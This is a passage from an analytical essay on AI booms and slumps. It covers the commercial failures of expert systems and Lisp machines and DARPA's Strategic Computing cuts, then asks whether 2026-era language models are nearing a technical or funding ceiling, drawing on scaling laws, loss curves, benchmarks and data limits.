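But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method, because most expert-system companies had also chosen an awkward language, Lisp. Phillips explains that the facts an expert system needed were usually in the customer's databases and in programs written in languages such as Fortran or C, so somebody had to write software to connect them to the Lisp system. Few corporate programmers knew Lisp, and those who did earned very high salaries. Phillips says that as a result customers put very few of the expert systems of the 1980s into use.

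Companies that avoided Lisp or dropped it early did better. Phillips contrasts Neuron Data, which used standard languages from the start, with Teknowledge and Gold Hill, which were slow to switch. So some of the losses that look like a failure of expert systems resulted from the choice of Lisp. Weinreb's career also supports this. After building a database system for Lisp machines at Symbolics, he left in 1988 to found a company that sold one for C++, a more widely used language, and the company did very well.

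The expert-system companies had also misjudged their business. They sold general tools and expected customers to supply the knowledge, but most customers couldn't, so the companies had to send consultants to do it. This was less profitable than selling software, because a software company can produce another copy of a program for almost nothing, while a consultancy has to hire more people to grow. Venture capitalists had invested in the expectation of software profits, and they pressed the companies to produce more products even though customers needed more consulting.

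### Expert systems that paid

Some expert systems were plainly worth the money. American Express used one called Authorizer's Assistant to help staff decide whether a card purchase might be fraudulent. Weinreb cites an estimate that it earned an internal rate of return of 45 to 67 per cent, equivalent to a deposit earning that much interest a year. Like XCON, it handled the same kind of decision repeatedly, so the company could spread the cost of the rules over a huge number of cases.

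Later companies looked for similar tasks. Patrick Winston of MIT helped found Ascent Technology in 1986 to sell software for scheduling airport gates and staff. Phillips reports that the software eventually saved Delta Air Lines $50,000 to $100,000 a day at its Atlanta hub. Trilogy, which Stanford students started in 1990, sold in effect a general-purpose XCON for sales departments. It wrote its software in C++, supplied much of the knowledge itself and made consulting part of its business. By 1999 it had over 800 employees. Both companies combined rules with other techniques, and the expert system was only a small part of Ascent's gate-scheduling product, so they are better evidence that rules were useful than that they were enough on their own.

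### Separating the losses

Weinreb writes that Symbolics made many of its sales on the promise of expert systems, and that a backlash against these systems came around 1988. But Symbolics had been losing money since 1986, when software companies were still trying to reach more customers by moving to ordinary computers. The backlash therefore cannot have started the losses, though it may have prevented a recovery. Cheaper workstations and better Lisp compilers are the more likely cause, so the collapse of the Lisp machine market is weak evidence that AI had reached a technical limit.

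The four best-known companies selling expert-system software, Carnegie Group, IntelliCorp, Inference and Teknowledge, all lost money and cut staff in 1987 and 1988, even though cheaper workstations meant that customers no longer needed a $65,900 machine to run the software. Their losses are better explained by the cost of writing and maintaining rules, and by the decision to sell tools in a language few customers could use, than by the cost of hardware. Companies could solve the language problem by switching to another language, and several did, but nobody found a comparable remedy for the cost of writing and maintaining rules. That technical limit probably explains why expert systems stayed a modest business even after the mistakes of the 1980s.

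The companies' later histories fit this division fairly well. Phillips traced what became of thirteen AI companies by 1999. Both Lisp machine makers on the list, Symbolics and LMI, had gone bankrupt. Of the eleven software companies, Phillips listed only Palladian, which sold programs that gave financial advice to managers, as bankrupt. The others survived independently or as part of a larger company, mostly by applying their software to a particular task such as customer service or managing computer networks.

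One of LMI's projects outlived it in the same way. LMI had developed PICON, an expert system for controlling industrial processes. In the summer of 1986, as LMI was running out of money, the people who worked on PICON left to found Gensym. By 1999 Gensym had more than 250 employees and revenues of $35 million a year, more than three times LMI's sales in 1984.

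## Why DARPA cut Strategic Computing

At the end of the 1980s, DARPA retreated from AI within its Strategic Computing programme, deepening the slump among Lisp machine makers. By 1986 the programme supplied about half the budget of the agency's computing office. DARPA did not end it early. It spent $1,000.4 million on the programme from 1983 to 1993, almost exactly the promised $1 billion, according to agency accounts that Roland and Shiman obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. But DARPA had set out to build machines that could see, hear, speak and reason, and by the end it was mainly building fast computers for scientific calculation.

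### The plan of 1983

Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, believed the country had many good computer researchers who had been short of money since the cuts of the mid-1970s. He wanted to fund them broadly and see what they produced. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, had to sell the idea to Congress. Japan's Fifth Generation project and Ronald Reagan's military build-up made that much easier.

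Cooper thought Congress and the armed services would pay only for products, so he insisted on three military applications. The army would get a self-driving vehicle. The air force would get the Pilot's Associate, a group of five expert systems to advise a pilot in flight, and the navy would get battle management programs to help commanders plan. He expected the demands of these projects to advance the research.

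In its plan, DARPA assumed that AI's methods were nearly ready and mainly lacked computing power. It estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, at least 250 times the 30 to 40 million that computers could manage in 1983. DARPA hoped to close this gap with parallel computers, which divide a task among many processors. It also wanted a general-purpose expert system that other contractors could adapt to their own subjects. This system was to hold 30,000 rules and apply 12,000 of them a second.

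This makes Strategic Computing a fairly direct test of the ceiling account, which implies that much faster computers should have helped only a little.

The timetable made the test less conclusive. Cooper's applications started at the same time as the research that was supposed to make them possible. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the vehicle contract in August 1984, but MIT did not get its vision research contract until a year later, so the vehicle's engineers had to begin with whatever they could buy.

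### Planned and actual budgets

Roland and Shiman give most of the yearly totals. The AI column covers research on subjects such as expert systems, vision, speech and language, but not the three applications.

| Fiscal year | Original plan | Actual budget | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68.2 million | No figure |
| 1986 | $150 million | $116 million | $19.8 million (17%) |
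| 1987 | $150 million | $102.3 million | $22.9 million (22%) |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million | No figure |
| 1990 | $150 million | Under $100 million | No figure |

The 1986 figure includes $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University. The 1988 figure is uncertain because DARPA's annual report put it at $115 million.

Most of the early funding shortfall came from decisions unrelated to the programme's results. In 1985 DARPA lost its research on gallium arsenide chips to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme. That December, Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic cuts to reduce the federal deficit. He exempted missile defence and military personnel, so the rest of the Defense Department had to give up more. DARPA's leaders also had other priorities, including an aircraft meant to fly into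 the stratosphere, which took $100 million in 1987.

These cuts were a funding shock, but AI research largely escaped them. During 1986 the AI research budget fell by 8 per cent, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, while the budget for developing new computers fell by 38 per cent. AI researchers suffered indirectly, because DARPA could no longer afford to buy them as many of the new machines. Some application projects never got the parallel computers they expected.

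### The autonomous land vehicle

Martin Marietta's vehicle was a fibreglass box on eight wheels, nine feet wide and fourteen feet long. A video camera photographed the road, a program found the road's edges in the picture, and a second program calculated a path between them. Later versions also had a laser scanner to measure distances.

| Date | Conditions | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | About a kilometre of paved, mostly straight road | 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or 3.5 km/h |
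| November 1985 | Straight road, a sharp curve and a T-junction | Passed; the target was 10 km/h on the straight and 3 km/h on the curve |
| Summer 1987 | Open country with gullies, bushes and rocks | Followed a route that its own program had planned from a digital map |
| November 1987 | Road with plastic rubbish bins as obstacles | Up to 20 km/h, averaging 14 km/h; up to 8 km/h around the bins |

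The vehicle met its targets, but it was unreliable when conditions changed. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt from other vehicles' tyres caused errors in the vision system, as did the low autumn sun glittering on polished pebbles in the road surface. One road-finding program worked only on flat ground, and another handled hills but not curves. A third handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Faster hardware would have fixed the third program's problem, but it would not have helped a program distinguish a shadow from the edge of a road.

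On 6 November 1987, the day after the last demonstration, DARPA officials and outside researchers met at the test site near Denver to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's work but called the project "too much demo-driven". He said the engineers put much of their effort into finding existing techniques that would get them through the next demonstration, instead of using the programme's new research. Kanade's university was building a rival vehicle, so he was not a neutral judge, but Roland and Shiman reach much the same conclusion.

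DARPA then dropped the remaining targets and kept the vehicle only as a test bed for researchers. It cost $3 million to $4 million a year, and few researchers used it. The army had never shown much interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, slightly later than the usual date of 1987, which is when development ended.

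### The Pilot's Associate and battle management

The Pilot's Associate is a better example of DARPA damaging work that was going well. Two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft, demonstrated their systems in March 1988. McDonnell's did poorly, but Carl Lizza, an air force scientist on the project, thought Lockheed's showed "the power and promise of the technology". Shortly afterwards, DARPA told the air force to stop experimenting and deliver a low-risk product for an existing aircraft. A presidential commission had recommended that DARPA build more prototypes for the armed services, and Congress wanted results.

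Lockheed's engineers responded by choosing more conservative technology, partly because they were struggling to make the system work in real time. DARPA officially called the final version, demonstrated in 1992, an "unqualified success". Lizza thought it had failed, and no such system was in service by the end of the decade. Politics seems to have hurt the project at least as much as any technical limit, although the difficulty of working in real time was a technical problem.

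The battle management project went best. An expert system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii tracked which ships were ready for duty and helped assign them. By 1987 the navy used it routinely, and it took 90 minutes to do work that had taken the staff about 15 hours. Its developers had installed an early version next to the operations room and improved it as officers tried it out.

A second system, aboard the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, also impressed the navy but could not run in real time. The Carnegie Mellon researchers who built it had no security clearance, so the navy removed all the classified facts, which made up most of the expert system's knowledge, before sending it back to them for improvement.

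### Where faster computers helped

Speech recognition improved quickly. In January 1986 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a program that recognised 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker. By 1987 its vocabulary was 1,000 words, with 95 per cent accuracy, but it took ten seconds to process each second of speech. Two years later the university's Sphinx program handled 1,000 words at nearly the speed of speech, with 94 per cent accuracy.

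Roland and Shiman write that by the end of the programme researchers had met the original goal of 10,000 words. That may be generous, because in 1990 DARPA's speech research manager was aiming for only 5,000 words of spontaneous speech by 1993, and the programs still could not cope with noise or a speaker under stress. Even so, the progress was large, due in good part to faster computers, which also helped programs that answered typed questions in English.

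Vision and general-purpose expert systems gained much less. Computers could process images but lacked a reliable method for interpreting them. In its 1987 plan for the second half of the programme, DARPA no longer promised a machine that could scout changing surroundings by 1993.

DARPA intended other contractors to use the general-purpose expert system that Teknowledge and IntelliCorp were building, but neither company delivered one they could use. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led Teknowledge's work, wrote in 1987 that the aim was 10,000 rules or more, a third of the original target. By 1992 he made no predictions about speed and wrote that the field had no theory of how to organise knowledge so that such systems could grow. He had a strong interest in defending the technology, so this is strong evidence of a limit in the method.

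IntelliCorp's failure had a financial cause as well. Its research leader, Richard Fikes, left in October 1987 for a university job with steadier funding. According to Roland and Shiman, the remaining researchers each worked on their own part of the system, and nobody made the parts fit together.

### Schwartz's reasons

Jacob "Jack" Schwartz, a computer scientist at New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in the autumn of 1987. He did not especially want the job but accepted it as a favour to Craig Fields, a senior official at the agency.

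Schwartz had already explained his doubts about AI in a 1987 encyclopedia of the field. He argued that researchers had found no general principles by which a program could organise its own knowledge. In his view, expert systems worked because of clever programming for narrow subjects, and each new subject would probably need its own. If he was right, no one could build a general-purpose expert system with the ideas of the day.

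Schwartz thought that computers were still too slow for AI and, more importantly, that its algorithms broke down on larger problems. He did not think AI was impossible in principle, but he believed that more money would not produce the ideas it lacked. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, which no number of oarsmen could do, however hard anyone drove them.

He also thought DARPA's budget was too small to force a technology forward, since IBM alone was spending about $1 billion a year to keep up with Japanese mainframes. He thought the agency should instead wait for a technology that was already moving quickly, as a surfer waits for a wave, and he believed the next wave was parallel computing.

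Schwartz, who made the cuts, attributed them to AI's technical limits. He had made this argument in writing before he controlled the budget, so he probably did not invent it to justify saving money. However, he had worked on parallel computers at New York University, and his judgement favoured his own subject.

The way Schwartz reviewed the projects also made people doubt that he was open to persuasion. On the West Coast, contractors came one at a time into a hotel dining hall, stood at the far end from Schwartz, and had 15 minutes or less to justify their funding. Fikes called it "Kafkaesque". At Carnegie Mellon, Allen Newell and Raj Reddy presented three years of measured progress in speech, navigation and language. Schwartz replied that he saw no improvement, because there were no new ideas. But Feigenbaum thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

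### Whether the cuts were "brutal"

The budgets show a large cut to AI funding but not an end to it, although popular accounts often repeat the writer Pamela McCorduck's description of Schwartz cutting AI "deeply and brutally".

| Budget | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI and robotics in the computing office | $47 million in 1987 | Under $31 million in 1989 | At least −34% |
| Basic AI research, outside Strategic Computing | About $34.8 million | $21.8 million a year later | −37% |
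| Expert systems | $5.2 million in 1988 | $3 million in 1990 | −42% |

At least the first and third rows use projected budgets, because Roland and Shiman could not find the final spending figures. In *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of their book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, John Alic also complains that they don't indicate how much DARPA and other agencies were spending on similar work. Researchers who lost Strategic Computing contracts may have found money elsewhere, so the table cannot show how much funding US AI research lost overall.

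The budget fell by a third in two years, so "deeply" is fair, but "brutally" describes the reviews better than the size of the cut. Computer designers had lost a larger share of their budget in a few months of 1986, and few people call that earlier cut a winter.

Schwartz also cut selectively. He increased the budgets for speech recognition, where researchers were developing standard tests of their progress, and for Carnegie Mellon's vehicle. He started new research on neural networks and machine learning, the approaches that later revived the field. These choices suggest that he was trying, if harshly, to move money away from methods that had stalled, rather than simply to save it.

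The cuts did not last long either. Robert Simpson, a manager of the AI programme, compiled a list of more than 80 AI systems that were in use or had reached the prototype stage. The list did not persuade Schwartz, but it helped persuade Fields, who had earlier pressed for even larger cuts, to restore much of the 1991 funding for basic AI research. Schwartz left in September 1989. His successor, Barry Boehm, also restored AI funding, after visits from Feigenbaum, McCarthy and other leaders of the field.

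### The turn to high-performance computing

Schwartz moved some of the money he saved into software for parallel machines, but spending on the machines themselves at first stayed at around $20 million a year.

The larger change came from outside DARPA. Scientists in many fields wanted faster computers for problems such as weather prediction and drug design, and Congress worried that Japan would take over the supercomputer industry. In 1991 Congress passed the High Performance Computing Act. The White House had requested $638 million for high-performance computing across several agencies for fiscal 1992, $149 million more than the year before. Stephen Squires, who ran DARPA's research on parallel computers, moved his projects into the new effort. DARPA gradually stopped mentioning Strategic Computing in public, and the program ended on 30 June 1993.

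Schwartz was right that parallel computing was about to advance quickly. Squires had set a goal of a trillion operations a second by 1996, and Intel and Sandia National Laboratories reached it in December of that year. But parallel computing had some of AI's weaknesses. Congress's auditors complained in 1993 that DARPA had overemphasised hardware while the software was still primitive. Thinking Machines, the company that made the programme's best-known parallel computer, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Alic notes in Issues in Science and Technology that 90 per cent of its machines had gone to federal agencies or defence contractors. DARPA was therefore willing to keep supporting a technology with few private customers, as long as it was still improving.

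### Navlab and DART

Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, Navlab, began as a van that carried its computers, sensors and graduate students on board. In its first tests, in 1986, it moved ten centimetres a second. The researchers had no public demonstrations to prepare for, so they could try methods that might fail. Work on Navlab continued after the cancellation of Martin Marietta's vehicle, and its successor, Navlab II, drove at up to 62 miles per hour on the highway.

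Cancelling Martin Marietta's project and keeping Navlab now looks like a sensible choice. The work on driving was worth continuing, though much of the improvement came from neural networks, which Navlab II used and the planners of Strategic Computing had discounted.

DART, a tool for planning military transport, was one of the small, well-defined projects that Boehm chose after 1989. Planners had to decide which ships and aircraft to use, how to load them and what route each should take, which could take weeks by hand. DART was supposed to reduce this to hours. In 1990 the military used it to plan the move of an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

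Admirers of DART say it repaid DARPA's investment in AI. Roland and Shiman repeat the claim that its contribution to the Gulf War justified everything spent on AI during Strategic Computing, but they name no source and give no figure. A popular and much stronger claim is that DART had offset 30 years of the agency's AI spending by 1995.

The smaller claim is at least possible. DARPA spent about $20 million a year on AI research within the programme in 1986 and 1987. At that rate, the total over ten years would be around $200 million. But checking the claim requires an estimate of what the same move would have cost without DART, and neither version includes one. DART is good evidence that AI was useful to the military during the supposed winter, but the repayment claim deserves little weight.

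### The outcome of the Fifth Generation project

The Japanese project that had helped Cooper sell Strategic Computing is a useful comparison because the government funded it for its full ten-year term, which ended in 1992. Its researchers worked mainly on logic programming, in which a computer solves a problem by drawing inferences from stated facts and rules, and built parallel computers for it. The machines worked but had almost no commercial market, and in 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone. The project was still a long way from the goal that had alarmed Americans, which was to build computers that could converse and reason like people.

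The project trained researchers and strengthened Japanese computing. But Roland and Shiman conclude that the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during those ten years, even though only the American programme had erratic budgets.

The Japanese project missed its goals even though the government funded it patiently. This is a serious problem for the strongest version of the funding account, which implies that the methods of the 1980s would have succeeded if sponsors had been patient. The comparison has limits, because the Japanese also relied on special-purpose hardware, which ordinary processors overtook as they did the Lisp machine. The Pilot's Associate also suggests that cuts can do harm. But steady funding was not enough to rescue logic programming. Speech recognition advanced in the same years because its researchers had found a better method, even though their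 sponsor kept changing its plans.

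## Whether today's methods are near a ceiling

During Strategic Computing, faster computers helped speech recognition much more than general-purpose expert systems. The boom of the 2020s depends on large language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text, and so far these have behaved more like speech recognition. They could still be close to a technical ceiling. The methods that stalled in earlier decades gave some recognisable signs of it:

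- Progress shrank as problems got larger, as it did for search programs.
- Demonstrations did not carry over to ordinary use, as with SHRDLU's table top and Martin Marietta's vehicle.
- Correcting and updating a system used up much of what it saved, as it probably did for many buyers of expert systems.

Developers now use computing power on a model at three points. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as maths problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. At inference, when someone uses the model, it can write out a longer chain of reasoning before answering. Any one of these could reach a limit while the others kept improving the model.

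### The price of a lower error

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how developers calculate the loss, which measures a model's error in pretraining. They give the model the beginning of a text, note the probability it gave to the actual next token, and average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities across many predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

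A scaling law relates this loss to the compute, data and model size that went into the training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that the loss *L* falls as compute *C* to the power 0.05:

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05).

To cut the loss by 10 per cent, a developer must multiply the compute by *k*, where *k*^(−0.05) = 0.9. This gives *k* = 0.9^(−20), or about 8.2. A 20 per cent cut takes about 87 times as much compute, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much (2²⁰).

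Developers have since changed their models and data, so the exponent is now mainly of historical interest. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the general pattern has held while models grew by six orders of magnitude. It also warns that scaling laws are observed regularities that may break down, and that they do not predict how useful a model will be to its users.

Improving a language model resembles search in that each further gain multiplies the compute required. A program with ten choices at every step needs ten times the compute to look one step further, and a language model needs about eight times the compute to reduce its prediction error by another tenth. But a search program faces the combinatorial explosion again with every new problem, and a problem that takes thirty steps instead of ten needs 10²⁰ times as much compute. A developer pretrains a language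 model once, and the lower error can then help with any subject in the training text.

Small changes in loss can also matter a great deal. If the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the typical probability a model gives the right token rises only from 40 to 47 per cent. But the difference compounds over a passage of 100 tokens, and the better model gives the whole passage a probability about 3.3 million times as high (e^(0.15 × 100)).

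### OpenAI's flat years

Those two losses are OpenAI's. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued that progress at prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI. He also published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures, and the last column follows from them.

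| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing "groundbreaking results in mathematics" | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Pretraining improved very unevenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

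The 2026 models showed that pretraining had not reached its limit at the end of 2025, though anyone who saw this curve then could reasonably have concluded that it had.

The sudden improvement may have been a catch-up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power at once. If so, the rate of improvement in 2026 is a poor guide to 2027. But this explanation also weakens the case for a ceiling, because it attributes the flat years to trouble carrying out larger training runs rather than to a limit on what such runs can achieve.

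The curve has weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI measured the loss on a small collection of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports a worry that the company did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch to longer ones could have hidden some progress. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against compute. Without that chart, nobody outside the company can tell whether each improvement took more compute than the last.

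*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's losses have also fallen over time. Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 estimate, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The fall in Anthropic's losses makes it less likely that the overall decline is an accident of OpenAI's measurements, but it does not confirm the sevenfold acceleration.

### Reinforcement learning and its S-curve

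OpenAI's models improved by other means while its pretraining barely changed. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on Epoch's own index rose 90 per cent faster from April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

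This gain may have been a one-time increase in the rate of progress. In late 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running notes begun that year, that OpenAI's rate of progress had roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If both companies were benefiting from the same new method at different times, progress could continue at the faster rate without accelerating again.

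Reinforcement learning is also where researchers have written a ceiling directly into a formula. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a model's pass rate *R* to an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*).

Here *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *A* is the rate the curve approaches but never passes, *C*ₘ is the compute that brings half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent, with *A* at 80 per cent and *B* at 1. It reaches 50 per cent when the compute is *C*ₘ and 74.5 per cent with ten times as much. Another tenfold increase adds only about five points, bringing the pass rate to 79.4 per cent.

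That looks like a technical ceiling, but it applies to one training method on one set of tasks. A different method gives a different curve, possibly with a higher limit. According to the paper, methods that look better with little compute can also end up worse with a lot, so early results may lead developers to choose the wrong one.

It is hard to tell how close current models are to a plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the plateau typically appears late, well beyond the compute that most researchers can afford. Before then, a simpler law in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points fits about equally well. The fitted curves reliably predicted maths results at up to twice the compute they were fitted on, but did less well in coding and planning. A forecast that is accurate for one doubling gives little information about a limit five doublings away.

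Less is known about inference. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a puzzle METR took up in December. OpenAI's loss curve bends sharply in 2026, but two indexes of model capability show no matching break. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output, which pretraining loss does not measure. This is only a hypothesis, but the mismatch is a good reason not to assume that the sevenfold acceleration applies to ability.

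### Harder problems

The ceiling account predicts that progress should fade on harder tasks. In 2026 it mostly did the opposite.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects was at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic published the latest scores in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The other two tests in the table use unfamiliar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) report the early scores. Mowshowitz gives the later ones in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

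| Test | Earlier score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra); 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The freelance projects are the most informative of these, because they resemble what a customer would pay for. In Anthropic's table, the company's own Claude Opus 5.5 scores about 21 per cent, so the newer model roughly doubled the score. Even the best model falls short of a professional on more than half the projects.

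The mathematical results are more striking. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, and the company's AI, Claude, found the proof. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP conjecture (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) covers a disproof, dated 4 December, of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

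Theorem proving was Lighthill's clearest example of a field where search had failed. In 1973 people had to tell programs where to search, whereas language models now learn much of this from text and practice. NP-complete problems are still as hard in the worst case, but the proofs they have found show that this hardness prevented little progress.

Some of this success depends on very large amounts of inference. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on a problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. That is about a hundred years of work for a single agent. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen.)

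Mathematics may be unusually well suited to today's methods, as chess was to tree search. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so developers can reward correct work automatically and agents can discard failed attempts. Few jobs have such a clear test of success. The freelance scores suggest that the improvement extends beyond easily checked subjects, though less completely.

### More code, fewer extra releases

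The best evidence that AI's productivity gains carry over only weakly to final output comes from software. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match.

This could mean that much of the extra code was of little use. But it could also mean that writing code was never most of the work. Suppose coding takes up a share *s* of the effort behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast without changing anything else. Releases then rise by a factor of

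1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/2.8),

which is 1.3 when *s* is about 0.36. If coding were a little over a third of the job, perfectly good code would produce the same gap. The rest of the job includes deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to approve it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) gives some support to the more favourable reading. The study followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. If maintenance were already using up the savings, as it did with expert systems, more reversals would be one likely result. But a company can keep bad code and pay to maintain it for years, so the comparison with expert systems remains open.

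### Senator's comparison with expert systems

Senator compares the two booms and treats language models, like expert systems, as a way of capturing knowledge. The builders of expert systems wrote the knowledge down by hand, while language models learn it from text on the internet. Language models therefore have far broader knowledge, but nobody has checked all of it, and people can hardly inspect what a model has learned.

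That difference matters for brittleness. The order program that included a power supply with a spare disk drive failed because nobody had written a rule about spares. A language model was trained on a lot of text about spares. It can still get the order wrong, but its developers don't have to think of every exception beforehand, which is work that expert-system companies never managed to reduce.

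Senator also finds a similarity in non-technical failures. Expert systems often handled only a small part of a professional's work. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's time, so automating it did not help doctors much. The gap between coding and releases looks like the same problem, a non-technical limit on what a technology is worth.

Research has become more concentrated than it was in the 1980s. Senator counted 264 papers with "large language model" or its abbreviation in their titles at the main American AI conference in 2025, up from two in 2023. The first conference, in 1980, had eight papers with "expert" or "expert system" in their titles. The conference was much smaller then, so the comparison is rough. But if language models stall, more researchers will have to change direction.

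Senator describes three possible endings (disillusionment, realism and explosion) and considers a slow deflation towards realism the most hopeful and by far the most likely. However, the paper describes GPT-5 as very recent, so it predates the results of 2026. It also cites a finding that 95 per cent of companies' trials of generative AI were failing. That finding is less surprising given that the best agent at the time could properly complete only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects, and it is a weak guide to models that complete 41 per cent.

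The later results make disillusionment with the technology itself less likely. In mathematics, models have exceeded almost everyone's expectations, so the results already look more like an explosion. The software study still fits realism, with AI becoming a useful part of a process that people otherwise run much as before. The outcome may well differ by field.

### Running out of text

The strongest current argument for a nearby ceiling concerns data. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, a twelve-member panel that assesses the state of AI every five years concluded that scaling had driven the main advances of the past five years, but that new, high-quality data was now running short and compute for the leading models costs too much. Wooldridge, who wrote about the effect of NP-completeness on early AI, chaired the panel, and Norvig was a member.

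The complaint about cost is mainly about money, but a shortage of data could set a technical limit. If there is no more good text to learn from, buying faster machines will improve models less and less.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives this argument some experimental support. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of the public data and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Developers can't keep sorting through the same internet forever, so Patel and Han think the main source of progress in pretraining will stall if synthetic data (model-generated text used for training) proves to be of limited use. They had not tested whether it will, and saw no active reason to expect it.

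Their own results may also exaggerate the problem. A small model has little capacity, so its builders must choose its training text carefully, while a much larger model can also learn from mediocre text. Better designs may have helped mainly by making huge training runs possible, a benefit that experiments with small models cannot measure.

OpenAI's loss fell fastest in 2026, when the shortage should already have been slowing the decline. Pachocki's figures appeared twelve days after the panel's report, which warned that it would be out of date by the time anyone read it. The panel also expected progress to continue, with the next phase relying on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. AI recovered from its earlier limits in much the same way, by changing methods, but this time developers had started on the new methods while the old one was still improving.

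The data argument could still be right about pretraining. OpenAI thinks more large advances in pretraining are conceivable as early as 2027. If it trains on far more compute and still doesn't get the loss down to 0.70, a shortage of good text will be one of the more likely explanations.

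## Whether money could run out before progress does

On 20 November 2026, the day Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 14 per cent. They had lost 47.5 per cent of their value since 6 October (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). The proof and the fall in shares were probably unrelated, but they show that investors can lose confidence in AI while it is still improving.

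A lower share price becomes a funding shock only if companies respond by spending less or can no longer raise the money for data centres. A funding shock would matter more now than in the 1970s because scaling is so expensive. If cutting a model's prediction error by another tenth takes about eight times the compute, developers need ever larger budgets to keep improving at the same rate, unless chips get cheaper or methods get better. Progress could therefore slow for lack of money, even without a technical ceiling.

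### Four companies' budgets

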